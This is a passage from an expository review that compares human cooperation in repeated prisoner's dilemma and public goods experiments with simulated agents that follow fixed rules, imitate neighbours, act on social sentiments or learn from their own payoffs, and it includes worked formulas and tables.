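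Their participants also played each game only once. One-off games can show how much people cooperate at first, and perhaps why, but not whether cooperation declines or where it settles. The same limit applies to *A cross‐national analysis of sex differences in prisoner's dilemma games*, in which Dorrough and Glöckner (2019) tested 2,429 people in 12 countries, using samples representative of adults by age and sex. Women cooperated less than men, and the researchers traced this to expectations too, as women expected less cooperation from their anonymous partners. These data are a useful check on an agent's first move, but a language model that matched the average in all 12 countries could still behave quite unlike people from the second round on.

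### Cooperation recovers in pairs

In April 2011, a team in Madrid had 228 volunteers play in groups of two, three, four or five for about 100 rounds (Grujić, Eke and colleagues, 2012, *Three is a crowd in iterated prisoner's dilemmas*). The payoffs were the same as in the earlier Madrid grid experiment. As on the grid, each member of a group of three or more made a single choice per round, which applied to everyone else in the group.

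First-round cooperation was about the same in all group sizes, at roughly 60 percent or more. In groups of three to five, it then declined as usual. In pairs it also fell at first, but after about 20 rounds it began to rise and eventually passed 80 percent, with only brief setbacks. An experimenter who stopped after 20 rounds would have seen a decline in every group size and might have concluded that pairs and larger groups behave alike.

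Higher stakes in pairs cannot be the reason. The team paid a better exchange rate in smaller groups, but this did not fully make up for having fewer partners. Full cooperation earned each player 14 euro cents per round in a pair and 28 in a group of five.

A more serious concern is that, in half the sessions, a computer occasionally changed players' choices so that the researchers could observe rare situations more often. It could turn defections into cooperation between rounds 5 and 25, just before cooperation in pairs began to rise. Players knew that such changes could happen, and might have forgiven a defection more readily if they thought the computer had caused it. But in the doctoral thesis *Models of social behaviour based on game theory* (2012), Grujić compares sessions with and without the intervention and concludes that it did not influence the results.

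Moody conditional cooperation appeared in all four group sizes, but players were more likely to cooperate in pairs. Those who had just cooperated were very likely to do so again, and those who had just defected cooperated in the next round a little less than half the time. Choices from two rounds earlier had no significant additional effect.

The same type of rule can therefore go with opposite group curves. A constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose that players continue cooperating with probability 0.98 if everyone in their group cooperated in the previous round. In every other situation, they cooperate with probability 0.3. The game starts at 60 percent cooperation, and the rule never changes:

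| Round | Cooperation in pairs | Cooperation in groups of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 54% | 35% |
| 10 | 70% | 33% |
| Long run | 77% | 32% |

In a pair, both players cooperate by chance in 9 percent of the rounds that follow a failure (0.3 × 0.3), and they usually continue once they have done so. Five players all cooperate by chance in only about 0.2 percent of such rounds, and one lapse by any of them ends their cooperation. Real players respond more gradually, and the dip in Madrid lasted about 20 rounds, not two or three. Still, the example shows that the same kind of player can produce different results in pairs and in groups, so finding moody conditional cooperation in an artificial agent is not enough to predict which curve a population of such agents will produce.

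Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found that cooperation fell with group size even when the main payoffs stayed the same. Adding players usually changes how much each stands to gain or lose, which could also explain why larger groups cooperate less. In this experiment, groups of every size had the same payoffs for full cooperation, for full defection, and for being the only cooperator or the only defector. Players could also change their action at any moment instead of waiting for the next round. The researchers attribute the effect of group size to strategic uncertainty, because it is harder to be confident that everyone will cooperate in a larger group. The effect was weaker with payoffs that produced little cooperation anyway.

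### Hundreds of rounds with one partner

In the 1960s, Rapoport and Chammah reported an American experiment in which cooperation eventually recovered when the same two people played hundreds of rounds, as Colman, Pulford and Krockow (2018) recount in *Persistent Cooperation and Gender Differences in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Grujić nevertheless writes in the thesis that, to the author's knowledge, nobody had previously reported such a recovery in pairs. Researchers may have overlooked the earlier result partly because later economic experiments mostly used short matches. An experiment by Kümmerli and colleagues, for example, lasted 12 rounds and showed only the initial decline.

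Colman and colleagues had pairs in Britain play 300 rounds without a break and found no decline in cooperation until the last few rounds. They also call the evidence for a gradual decline in repeated two-player games unconvincing. Their result differs from the Madrid one, where cooperation in pairs fell at first, so the initial dip is less certain than the high level of cooperation later on. Neither experiment supports a lasting decline to a low plateau.

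The British experiment also reproduced Rapoport and Chammah's finding that men paired with men cooperated far more often than women paired with women, almost twice as often in the original study. Two human samples could therefore settle at quite different levels of cooperation just because one contained more men. If agents cooperate 15 percentage points less than one human sample, that gap may be no larger than the gap between two human samples.

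As on the grids, the average can hide large differences between pairs. For example, 80 percent cooperation could mean that four-fifths of pairs always cooperate and the rest never do.

### When players know the last round

Backward induction is a poor guide to how people start out in a game of known length, but it helps explain what they learn. Embrey and colleagues re-analysed five earlier experiments with 340 people and ran a new one in which people played 20 or 30 matches, each against a new partner. Matches lasted four or eight rounds, and the payoffs made cooperation either easy or difficult. Players earned 51 points each for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the easy version, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 63 points, and the cooperator earned 22. In the difficult version, they earned 87 and 5.

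To predict how often people cooperate in the first round, the researchers used a simple calculation. Suppose a player thinks the partner will either defect in every round or follow Grim, the strategy of permanent retaliation. How likely must Grim be for it to be worth playing Grim oneself? To make different games comparable, set the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and that for mutual defection to 0. Let g be the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator, ℓ the loss from being exploited, and H the number of rounds. If p is the probability that the partner plays Grim, then:

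- playing Grim earns H against Grim and −ℓ against constant defection, or pH − (1 − p)ℓ on average;
- always defecting earns 1 + g against Grim and 0 against constant defection, or p(1 + g) on average.

The two are equal when

p = ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g).

Economists use the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting to measure how much trust a player needs to start cooperating. A smaller basin means that the player needs less trust. Adding rounds shrinks the basin, because players can then benefit from mutual cooperation for longer while the loss from trusting a defector stays the same.

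| Version | Required probability p | First-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | First-round cooperation, matches 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | Last-round cooperation, matches 16–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

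The two middle rows, which are the most important, compare the difficult eight-round version with the easy four-round one. First-round cooperation was similar in both, as expected from their equal values of p. It should have been higher in the eight-round version if, as many researchers had assumed, people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. A gap of 12 percentage points opened up in the later matches. It was not statistically significant, but with only three sessions of each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of length.

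Earlier experiments had given conflicting results on whether people learn to cooperate or to defect as they play more matches. In Andreoni and Miller's ten-round matches, average cooperation rose from 17 percent in the first match to 47 percent in the last, and players began defecting later in the match as they gained experience. Selten and Stoecker, by contrast, saw cooperation break down earlier with experience.

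Embrey and colleagues explain the disagreement by two kinds of learning that have opposite effects on cooperation. At first, many people switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, they adopt threshold strategies, in which they cooperate as long as the partner does, up to some chosen round, and defect from then on. Learning to do this removes stray defections early in a match, so cooperation rises. But a player who expects the partner to defect from round seven does best to defect from round six, so players slowly shift to defecting earlier and cooperation falls. Researchers call this unravelling.

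The average can hide both changes. In the easy eight-round version, players first defected in round 5.3 on average in both halves of the experiment. Yet the share of play consistent with a threshold strategy rose from 57 percent in the first match to 89 percent in the last. Among pairs that got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier for every ten matches. Overall cooperation rose from 48 percent in the first match to 61 percent in the eighth, then fell to 52 percent by the thirtieth.

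People may also cooperate less in the last round because they expect their partners to do the same. Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments designed to separate this explanation from the strategic one, in which people cooperate less at the end because there is no future cooperation left to protect. Both experiments found mainly strategic motives.

### A month of ten-round matches

Thirty matches were too few to show whether unravelling would eventually destroy cooperation, so Embrey and colleagues simulated up to 1,000 matches with a learning model based on their participants' choices. In three of the four versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation stayed above 80 percent, though overall cooperation was still declining slowly.

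For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) recruited 113 residents of the United States and Canada through an online job marketplace to play 20 ten-round matches a day on 20 consecutive weekdays. The 94 who completed the experiment made about 3,700 choices each. The payoffs favoured cooperation. By the formula above, a player needed to think it only 11 percent likely that the partner would play Grim for cooperation to be the better choice, less than in any version Embrey and colleagues tested. More than 80 percent cooperated in the first round on the first day.

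For about a week, defection began earlier and earlier in the last rounds of a match, as expected. After the seventh day, the researchers could no longer detect a day-to-day change in when players first defected. Overall cooperation stayed above 84 percent throughout the month. Within a match, cooperation stayed high for most of the ten rounds and then dropped sharply, almost the reverse of the curve on the grids.

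Mao and colleagues attribute the stability to a minority of players who kept cooperating. They classified 36 of the 94 players as resilient cooperators, who rarely defected first and followed no fixed schedule when they did, even after others had exploited them in the final rounds for weeks. These players earned less than the others from the second day onwards. In a survey afterwards, 38 people described themselves in similar terms, including 33 of the 36. The remaining players gradually defected earlier, but only up to a point. With so many cooperative partners, someone who defected in round five would have given up several rounds of mutual cooperation for a single larger payoff.

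A simulation by Mao and colleagues supports this account. When the population consisted entirely of self-interested learners, cooperation unravelled to the first round. When 40 percent were resilient cooperators, the learners mostly settled on defecting from round nine, and cooperation remained stable for 4,000 matches. About 10 percent resilient cooperators were enough to prevent complete unravelling.

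Permanent stability in the simulation depends on the assumption that resilient cooperators never give up, but some real players did. One wrote that they started out cooperating but, after being cheated repeatedly, defected first in round ten, later in round nine and finally in round eight. More than 40 percent of players looked like committed cooperators at the beginning, so a one-day experiment would have overestimated their number. The 36 who remained had held out for a month, but nobody knows how many would have lasted a year. Players could also guess that they were meeting the same people again, which may have given them more reason to keep cooperating.

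Cooperation in the last two rounds also recovered overnight. It was about 14 to 17 percentage points higher in the first match of a day than in the last match of the day before, and then declined gradually again during the session. The simulation did not reproduce this recovery. An agent that learns only from the sequence of its past matches would not reproduce it either, because that sequence does not distinguish a night's break from the few seconds between two matches.

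### The pattern to expect from agents in each format

Agents that imitate people well should behave differently in different formats. A population whose cooperation falls to 30 percent would be close to the human result on a grid but far from it in a long game between pairs.

| Format | When cooperation falls | Level to expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with fixed neighbours, last round unknown | over about the first 20 to 25 rounds, sometimes more slowly afterwards | 15 to 35% |
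| Groups of three to five, about 100 rounds | early, from roughly 60% or more | no recovery like that in pairs |
| Public goods game in groups of four, ten periods | within the ten periods in most cities, but little in Athens, Muscat and Riyadh | 29 to 51% of the money on average, depending on cultural area |
| The same pair for 100 rounds or more | at most a temporary dip at the start | above 80% in Madrid, but dependent on who plays |
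| Pairs with a known last round, after practice | in the last few rounds of a match, if the payoffs favour cooperation | high until then; low from the start if the payoffs make trust too risky |

To match human pairs who know which round is last, agents also need comparable experience. Untrained agents should make scattered defections in their first match, as beginners do, and only in later matches settle into cooperating up to a chosen round. A language model that always cooperates until round nine of its first ten-round match will produce a curve like that of people who have already played for days.

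## Simulated players that follow set rules

The simplest agents to compare with people playing on a grid follow a rule that a researcher fixed in advance. Agents that use the rule measured in people show a decline and a plateau, but they reach the plateau within about five rounds. Agents that copy successful neighbours mostly end in full defection or full cooperation. Agents guided by social roles and sentiments hardly change their cooperation rate.

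### Agents that follow the rule measured in people

Agents can follow a simple version of moody conditional cooperation, the rule that fits people's choices on the grids, with just three parameters, p, q and r. An agent that has just cooperated does so again with probability r + pc, where c is the share of its neighbours who cooperated. An agent that has just defected cooperates next with probability q.

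Now suppose that every agent's neighbourhood has the same cooperation rate c as the whole population. A share c of agents have just cooperated and a share 1 − c have just defected. The cooperation rate in the next round, c′, consists of those who continue and those who return:

c′ = c(pc + r) + (1 − c)q.

In an illustrative case, p = 0.30, r = 0.45, q = 0.20, and 60 of 100 agents cooperate in the first round. Each of the 60 cooperates again with probability 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.63, so about 38 continue. Each of the 40 defectors switches to cooperating with probability 0.20, which adds about 8, so the second round has about 46 cooperators. The next three rounds have about 38, 34 and 32, and the rate approaches 30 percent. At that level, about 14 agents stop cooperating in each round and about 14 others start, so the rate stays constant although individuals keep switching.

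Cooperation declines in this example, even though no agent learns, because it starts at a higher level than the rule can sustain. The researcher has to choose that starting level, and the rule does not explain why it is high.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested whether treating every neighbourhood as average distorts the result. They extended the rule slightly so that the chance of returning to cooperation also depends on the neighbours, and added some agents who mostly cooperate or mostly defect. They simulated 10,000 agents on a square grid, on a random network, on a network with a few highly connected agents, and in a population without fixed neighbours. Cooperation settled at the same level in all four cases, and the averaged equation predicted that level accurately.

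The table shows the results of the same calculation for rules fitted to human choices. The Plön row uses the rule from the re-analysis by Grujić and colleagues. The next two rows use straight lines that Grujić and colleagues fitted to the choices of all players in Madrid. The last row uses the mixed population for which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues plotted the decline.

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Settles at |
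| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illustrative values | 60% | 46% | 38% | 34% | 32% | 30% |
| Plön | 70% | 36% | 24% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Madrid, first fixed game | 59% | 39% | 31% | 29% | 28% | 28% |
| Madrid, second fixed game | 32% | 28% | 25% | 23% | 22% | 21% |
| Madrid, mixed population | 59% | 49% | 42% | 38% | 36% | 34% |

All of these curves have the right general shape, but they fall much too fast. With the rule from the first Madrid game, about nine-tenths of the decline happens by the third round, whereas the students' decline took about 25 rounds.

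The equation also shows why the decline is so fast. Near the plateau, the remaining distance is multiplied each round by 2pc + r − q, which is 0.43 for the illustrative values, so more than half of it disappears every round. To spread the decline over 25 rounds, this factor would have to be about 0.88. With the same p and the same plateau, that would require r = 0.76 and q = 0.06, meaning that agents would nearly always repeat their last choice. For all players in the first Madrid game, r and q were about 0.44 and 0.22, so people switched far too often for a fixed rule of this kind to produce their slow decline.

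A more likely explanation for the slow part is that the rule itself changed during the game. In the first Madrid game, students became less likely to return to cooperation after defecting. Even a small change of this kind has a large effect. If q drifts from 0.20 down to 0.13 in the illustrative example, the plateau falls from 30 to 21 percent. The cooperation rate would stay close to the falling plateau, because it needs only a few rounds to adjust. People would then show a quick initial drop followed by a slow fall, much as the Zaragoza pupils did. But an agent whose rule drifts no longer follows a fixed rule, and the drift itself needs an explanation.

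### What the Madrid simulations reproduced

Grujić and colleagues simulated the Madrid grid with 169 identical agents that followed their fitted rule and started at a level of cooperation similar to the experiment's. Cooperation settled at 28 percent with the rule from the first game and at 22 percent with the rule from the second fixed game. The averaged equation gives almost exactly the same figures. The team considers both levels a good match for the students, although it puts cooperation in the experiment at around 20 percent.

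This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The team estimated the rule from how often students continued or resumed cooperating, and those rates already roughly determine the average level of cooperation, so agents that switch at the same rates will cooperate about as much as the students did. The average also covers all 47 rounds, including the early ones with high cooperation, which probably explains why the first rule settles several points too high.

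Identical agents did not reproduce the differences between individual students, which is a more demanding test. Their total earnings varied much less than the students' did, and the distribution of the number of rounds in which each agent cooperated had a single narrow peak. In Madrid, 15 of the 169 students never cooperated in the first game. If one of the identical agents defects in the first round, it has about a 20 percent chance of switching to cooperation after each defection, so the chance that it defects in all 46 remaining rounds is less than 1 in 20,000. It would take hundreds of simulated games to see one such agent.

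The team therefore built a mixed population with the same number of each type as in the experiment. Most agents followed the moody rule, now fitted to the responsive students only, and the others stuck to one choice all or most of the time. Cooperation settled at 28 percent in the first game and 23 percent in the second, so the mixture barely changed the level. But earnings and individual cooperation now varied about as widely as among the students, especially in the second game.

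However, the mixed model succeeds partly because the researchers took the number of students at each extreme directly from the experiment. They did not try to predict the mix of types in a new group.

Agents of this kind also cannot be used to predict what would happen in a different game. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues point out that the rule does not include payoffs once its parameters are fixed. If an experimenter doubled the reward for mutual cooperation, these agents would behave the same way, while people in other experiments cooperated more when the payoffs favoured it.

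### Copying the best earner

Imitators do respond to payoffs. The Madrid team based its experiment on simulations that the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. In those simulations, each agent copies the choice of the neighbour who earned the most in the last round, if that neighbour earned more than the agent did. Otherwise it keeps its own choice.

With Madrid's payoffs and eight neighbours per agent, this rule strongly favours cooperators who are clustered together. If four cooperators form a square surrounded by defectors, each has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 × 7 = 21. No defector touches more than two of the cooperators, so none earns more than 20. All twelve defectors around the square therefore switch to cooperation, and the group grows from four agents to 16 in one round and then keeps expanding.

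A single defector among cooperators, however, earns 8 × 10 = 80, more than anyone nearby, and all eight neighbours copy it. The resulting block of nine defectors stops growing because its highest-earning members now earn only 50, while the cooperators next to the block also see cooperators further out who earn 56, and copy them instead. On a grid of 169 agents, this leaves 95 percent cooperating.

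When 55 or 60 percent of agents cooperate at random positions, most defectors initially earn more than the cooperators around them, so cooperation falls sharply. If a compact group of cooperators survives, it can then take over most of the grid; otherwise, cooperation disappears. When Grujić and colleagues simulated the rule with the payoffs and grid of their experiment, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100 percent, depending on the starting positions, and never near the students' level.

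Simulated players that imitate others can match the human curve if they also make many random choices. To model the Plön experiment, Grujić and colleagues simulated players that sometimes copied the best earner and otherwise cooperated or defected with equal probability. They started the simulation at 70 percent cooperation and varied the share of random choices over time, as estimated from the data. The simulated cooperation level matched the experiment well.

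However, almost all of the cooperation in this model comes from the random choices. The best earner is nearly always a defector, so an agent that imitates will defect. An agent that chooses at random in 40 percent of rounds will cooperate in about half of those, or 20 percent of all rounds. Cooperation declines because the researchers set the share of random choices to fall over time. The imitation rule adds little beyond a constant tendency to defect.

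Random choices also break up groups of cooperators before they can grow, so cooperation stays equally low whether neighbours are fixed or shuffled. Without random choices, cooperation with fixed neighbours first drops and then recovers as groups form, provided the grid is large enough, while with shuffled neighbours it falls to zero. People in Plön behaved about the same in both conditions, which is another reason to doubt that they followed the pure imitation rule.

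The re-analysis also simulated the Fermi rule, a form of imitation in which an agent becomes gradually more likely to switch as the payoff advantage of a neighbour with the opposite choice grows. The agent may also copy a neighbour who earned less. With values fitted to the Plön data and random exploration added, this rule also produced the same cooperation level with fixed and shuffled neighbours. Grujić and Lenaerts consider comparing payoffs in this way closer to what their participants in Brussels did, but their experiment does not show that imitation alone can produce the plateau.

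### Copying neighbours at random

People may also copy others to fit in, regardless of who earned most. Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2014), in *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation*, combined this imitation with copying the best earner. At each update, an agent copies a randomly chosen neighbour with a fixed probability, and otherwise applies Nowak and May's rule. Their simulations used 3,000 agents on irregular networks.

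When agents on a grid copy each other at random, each agent's choice is copied once per round on average, so the expected cooperation rate stays where it started. The actual rate drifts by chance, and in a finite population this drift eventually leads everyone to make the same choice, though this takes a very long time in large populations. Random copying alone would therefore not produce a systematic early decline like the one people show.

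With both kinds of copying, most of the populations that Vilone and colleagues simulated ended with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. A lasting mixture appeared only in a small range of settings, where agents copied at random most of the time and earned little from mutual defection. In that range, the time to reach agreement grew exponentially with the number of agents, so a large population would stay mixed indefinitely. When the researchers replaced copying the best earner with either of two other common imitation rules, every population reached full agreement. Under one rule, an agent compares itself with a single random neighbour, and under the other, it copies neighbours in proportion to what they earned.

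The same study produced moody conditional cooperation in agents whose rules did not include moods. Vilone and colleagues used payoffs like those in the Madrid experiment and set random copying to 30 percent, because at most about 70 percent of human choices in the experiments looked like imitation of the best earner. The agents' choices then followed nearly the same pattern as people's.

But the pattern appeared only while the population was still changing, on its way to full cooperation. Cooperation in human groups on grids moves slowly in the other direction, if it keeps changing at all. Vilone and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. Agents can therefore match the human rule for individual choices without reproducing the human trend in cooperation. Vilone and colleagues also state that their mechanism is sufficient but not necessary for the moody pattern, since learning could produce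 it too, as Cimini and Sánchez (2014) proposed in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*.

### Agents guided by social sentiment

The sociologist David Heise developed affect control theory in the 1970s. It assumes that people try to behave in keeping with the social roles they and others occupy. *Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) turned the theory into a method for building artificial agents.

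According to the theory, people in the same culture largely agree on how good, powerful and active a given kind of person or action is. Researchers measure these sentiments in surveys, on three scales from −4.3 to 4.3. Professors, for example, score 1.7 for goodness, 1.8 for power and 0.5 for activity, while students score 1.8, 0.7 and 1.2. Events can temporarily change these impressions. A professor who yells at a student seems less nice and more agitated than professors in general.

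Deflection measures how far such temporary impressions are from the usual sentiments:

D = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − τᵢ)².

Here, f stands for the usual scores, τ for the scores after the event, and the weights w are normally all 1. The sum covers nine numbers, three each for the person acting, the action and the person affected. In an invented example, yelling at a student changes the professor's scores to 0.2, 1.5 and 1.5, so the professor's part of the deflection is 1.5² + 0.3² + 1.0² = 3.34. If advising the student leaves the professor's scores at 1.6, 1.9 and 0.5, that part is 0.02. The theory holds that people find deflection unpleasant and tend to choose actions that keep it low, so it predicts that professors will advise students more often than they yell at them. Researchers predict the scores after an event with equations fitted to survey ratings of a few hundred events.

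Hoey and colleagues extended the theory in a model called BayesACT. A BayesACT agent is uncertain about who it is dealing with, and even about its own role. It represents each role as a probability distribution over the three scales, which it updates as it observes what happens. It also has explicit rewards, such as points in a game, so it can weigh its goals against its social role. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (Hoey and MacKinnon, 2019) later describes this balance as depending on how uncertain or unpredictable the situation is.

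In a prisoner's dilemma, each agent's role is a random mixture of "friend", with a goodness score of 2.8, and "scrooge", with −2.2. Cooperation corresponds to a kind action and defection to an unkind one. Two friends tend to cooperate and two scrooges tend to defect. When a friend meets a scrooge, the friend still cooperates, because a kind action suits a friend, but the scrooge defects. The agent searches possible future moves, favouring those with low deflection, and picks the one with the highest expected reward. With more computing time, it considers more alternatives and so plays more strategically.

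### BayesACT agents and imitators on the same networks

Jung and Hoey tested both kinds of agent under the same conditions. Each simulation had 169 agents of one kind, the same number as in Madrid, playing for 60 rounds. The researchers used a square grid and two random networks, with an average of 5.14 and 8.48 neighbours per agent. They combined each network with three sets of payoffs:

| Payoffs | T | R | P | S | Gain from defecting |
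| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First set | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | large |
| Second set (weak game) | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 percent against cooperators, none against defectors |
| Third set | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 | small |

Jung and Hoey tested six versions of BayesACT. Three used default sentiments for the two choices, taken from the words "flatter" and "abandon". The other three used sentiments from a survey of people who had played the game. Within each group, the versions had 0, 1 or 10 seconds of computing time. The imitators followed the mixed rule of Vilone and colleagues, with the share of random copying set from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Jung and Hoey ran 20 games for each of the 17 types of agent in each of nine combinations of network and payoffs, a total of 3,060 simulations.

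The cooperation rate of BayesACT agents was almost flat. Where it declined, it typically fell by less than 5 percentage points. In one setting with the first set of payoffs, it fell from 32.8 percent in the first round to 28.2 percent in the last. This final level is well within the human range, but the agents started near it and showed little of the decline seen in humans.

Cooperation among agents that imitate others changed far too much to match the human pattern. In one setting with the same payoffs and grid, where agents copied at random half the time, cooperation fell from 51 to 3 percent in four rounds and later reached zero. In other settings, it rose above its starting level and stayed there. Games with identical settings sometimes ended at opposite extremes of cooperation.

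How much BayesACT agents cooperate also depends heavily on how a researcher sets them up. On one random network with the third set of payoffs, average cooperation was 50 percent for default agents with no computing time and 39 percent for those with 10 seconds. For agents with survey-based sentiments, it was 69 and 49 percent. A version that happened to end near 30 percent would therefore need to match people in other ways before the agreement was convincing.

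### The claim to match four of five human properties

Jung and Hoey took five properties of human play from the 2014 comparison of the grid experiments. They report that BayesACT agents clearly reproduced three of them and partly reproduced a fourth, moody conditional cooperation, while imitators reproduced only one. BayesACT agents did not reproduce the fifth, the early decline followed by a plateau. Their detailed results are less favourable to BayesACT than this summary. Percentages in the table are shares of settings that passed, except in the first row, where they are shares of rounds.

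| Human property | BayesACT, default sentiments | BayesACT, survey-based sentiments | Imitators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar cooperation on all three networks | 96% | 91% | 6% |
| Early decline, then a low plateau | not reproduced | not reproduced | not reproduced |
| Agents who cooperate more earn less | 100% | 74% | 30% |
| Moody: more cooperation after cooperating | 100% | 4% | 100% |
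| Conditional: more cooperation near cooperators | 22% | 44% | 100% |
| Types of player in the human order | 100% with no computing time | 0% | 3% |

Moody conditional cooperation requires both a moody and a conditional part. Jung and Hoey state that BayesACT agents reproduced it in over two-thirds of cases, but at most seven of the 54 BayesACT settings, or 13 percent, can have shown both parts. With default sentiments, the conditional part appeared in six of 27 settings. With survey-based sentiments, the moody part appeared in only one of 27. One version did show the conditional part in two-thirds of its settings, but the moody part appeared in none of them.

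The conditional effect was also tiny where it appeared. In one default setting, agents cooperated 50.5 percent of the time when most of their neighbours had cooperated and 49.1 percent when most had defected. This difference is statistically significant only because each setting produced about 200,000 choices. The responsive students in Madrid, after cooperating themselves, reacted to their neighbours far more strongly than the agents did.

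For player types, Jung and Hoey required agents with mixed behaviour to be the largest group, followed by those that mostly cooperate or mostly defect, and then by those that always do one or the other. Default agents with no computing time met this condition in every setting. But on one network with the third set of payoffs, agents with 1 or 10 seconds of computing time failed it because more of them mostly defected than behaved in a mixed way. People also sometimes fail to meet the condition. In the second fixed game in Madrid, more students always cooperated than mostly cooperated, and Plön had no mostly cooperative players.

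The comparison is somewhat unfair to the imitators. Jung and Hoey counted a round as a failure whenever cooperation differed significantly between networks. Late in one game, rates of 0.00, 0.24 and 0.03 percent still counted as different, although 0.24 percent is only eight choices out of 3,380. Jung and Hoey also point out that they tried just three sets of payoffs, so they may have missed settings in which imitators do better.

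The version that best supports the claim of four out of five has default sentiments and no computing time. Its results closely resemble those of agents who ignore one another. If each agent tossed its own coin with a fixed bias in every round, the agents would cooperate equally often on every network, because they would not react to neighbours. Those who cooperated more would earn less, because defecting always earns more against the same neighbours. With a suitable range of biases, the agents would also fall into the required types. They would seem moody too, because stable differences between individuals can look like moods.

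Jung and Hoey's figures allow a rough check of this explanation. On the random network with about five neighbours per agent and the third set of payoffs, 6 percent of agents always defected, 29 percent mostly defected, 32 percent were mixed, 29 percent mostly cooperated and 5 percent always cooperated. Suppose each agent in the middle three groups cooperates at random in each round with a fixed probability of one-sixth, one-half or five-sixths, the midpoint of its group's range. Agents would then cooperate 68 percent of the time after cooperating and 32 percent after defecting. The rates in the simulation were 69 and 31 percent, so stable differences between agents are enough to account for nearly all of their apparent moodiness.

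This also fits how the agents work, since each begins with a random role between friend and scrooge, and by default this role changes only slowly. A friend therefore keeps cooperating for most of the game and a scrooge keeps defecting. Agents with sentiments from a survey of actual players lack this division, which makes them less human-like than the default agents. In one setting, 99 percent of them showed mixed behaviour, and they cooperated about as often after defecting as after cooperating. Jung and Hoey suspect that the survey-based sentiments for the two choices are too similar. On the three scales, they are only 2.3 units apart, compared with 5.1 for the default sentiments, so the wrong choice causes less deflection.

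### Faster changes of role

Jung and Hoey propose letting the agents' roles change faster. BayesACT has a parameter that limits how much an agent can revise its view of itself and others after each round, and they left it at its default value. With a higher value, an agent would see defecting neighbours as unkind sooner and could retaliate earlier. Jung and Hoey expect this to make agents more responsive to their neighbours and to help produce the missing decline. They also suggest that agents keep a separate impression of each neighbour. In the simulations, every agent treated all its neighbours as a single opponent whose action was the average of theirs, so one defector among several cooperators had little effect.

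They did not test either change, and faster updating might not work. A friend cooperates even with a scrooge, so a lower opinion of its neighbours may not be enough to make it defect. Its view of itself would also have to change. If that happened too easily, defection could spread from neighbour to neighbour until nobody cooperated, as it did among many imitators. Faster updating could also erase the lasting differences between agents, which seem to be why the default version resembles human player types and moodiness. To produce a human-like curve, agents would have to change roles quickly enough for cooperation to fall over about 25 rounds, but enough of them would have to remain in a cooperative role to keep it from reaching zero.

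## Simulated players that learn from their own payoffs

Agents that learn from their own payoffs can take about as long as people did to reach a plateau, whereas agents that follow a fixed rule reach one within about five rounds because nothing about them changes during the game. The learning agents also behave like moody conditional cooperators, although they never see what their neighbours chose. But researchers set where these agents start, how fast they learn and how often they make mistakes, and those settings determine much of the resulting curve.

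### One round of aspiration learning

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published the basic model in 1955. Each agent has an intended probability of cooperating, p, and an aspiration level, A, which is the payoff it counts as good enough. An action that earned more than A becomes more likely in the next round, and one that earned less becomes less likely. The agent does not plan ahead and, unlike a Q-learning agent, does not estimate the long-run value of each action.

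Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, applied this model to a grid. Their agents turn each payoff, averaged over the four neighbours, into a stimulus s:

s = tanh[β(payoff − A)].

The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones into the range from −1 to 1. The sensitivity β determines how strongly the agent reacts to a given payoff. The new value of p depends on the stimulus and on what the agent did:

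| Last action | Payoff above A (s positive) | Payoff below A (s negative) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperated | p + (1 − p)s | p + ps |
| Defected | p − ps | p − (1 − p)s |

Ezaki and colleagues used payoffs of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. In an example with β = 0.2 and A = 0.5, an agent starts at p = 0.5 and two of its four neighbours cooperate. If the agent cooperates, it earns (3 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.5. The stimulus is tanh(0.2 × (1.5 − 0.5)) = 0.197, so p rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.197 = 0.60. If the agent defects, it earns (5 + 5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3. The stimulus is tanh(0.2 × (3 − 0.5)) = 0.462, so p falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.462 = 0.27.

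Both actions were satisfactory, but defecting paid more, so it gets the stronger push. If half the agents cooperate and half defect, their average p drops from 0.50 to 0.43 in one round. The same calculation for other numbers of cooperating neighbours gives:

| Cooperating neighbours | Payoff from cooperating | New p | Payoff from defecting | New p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
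| 1 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.73 | 5 | 0.14 |

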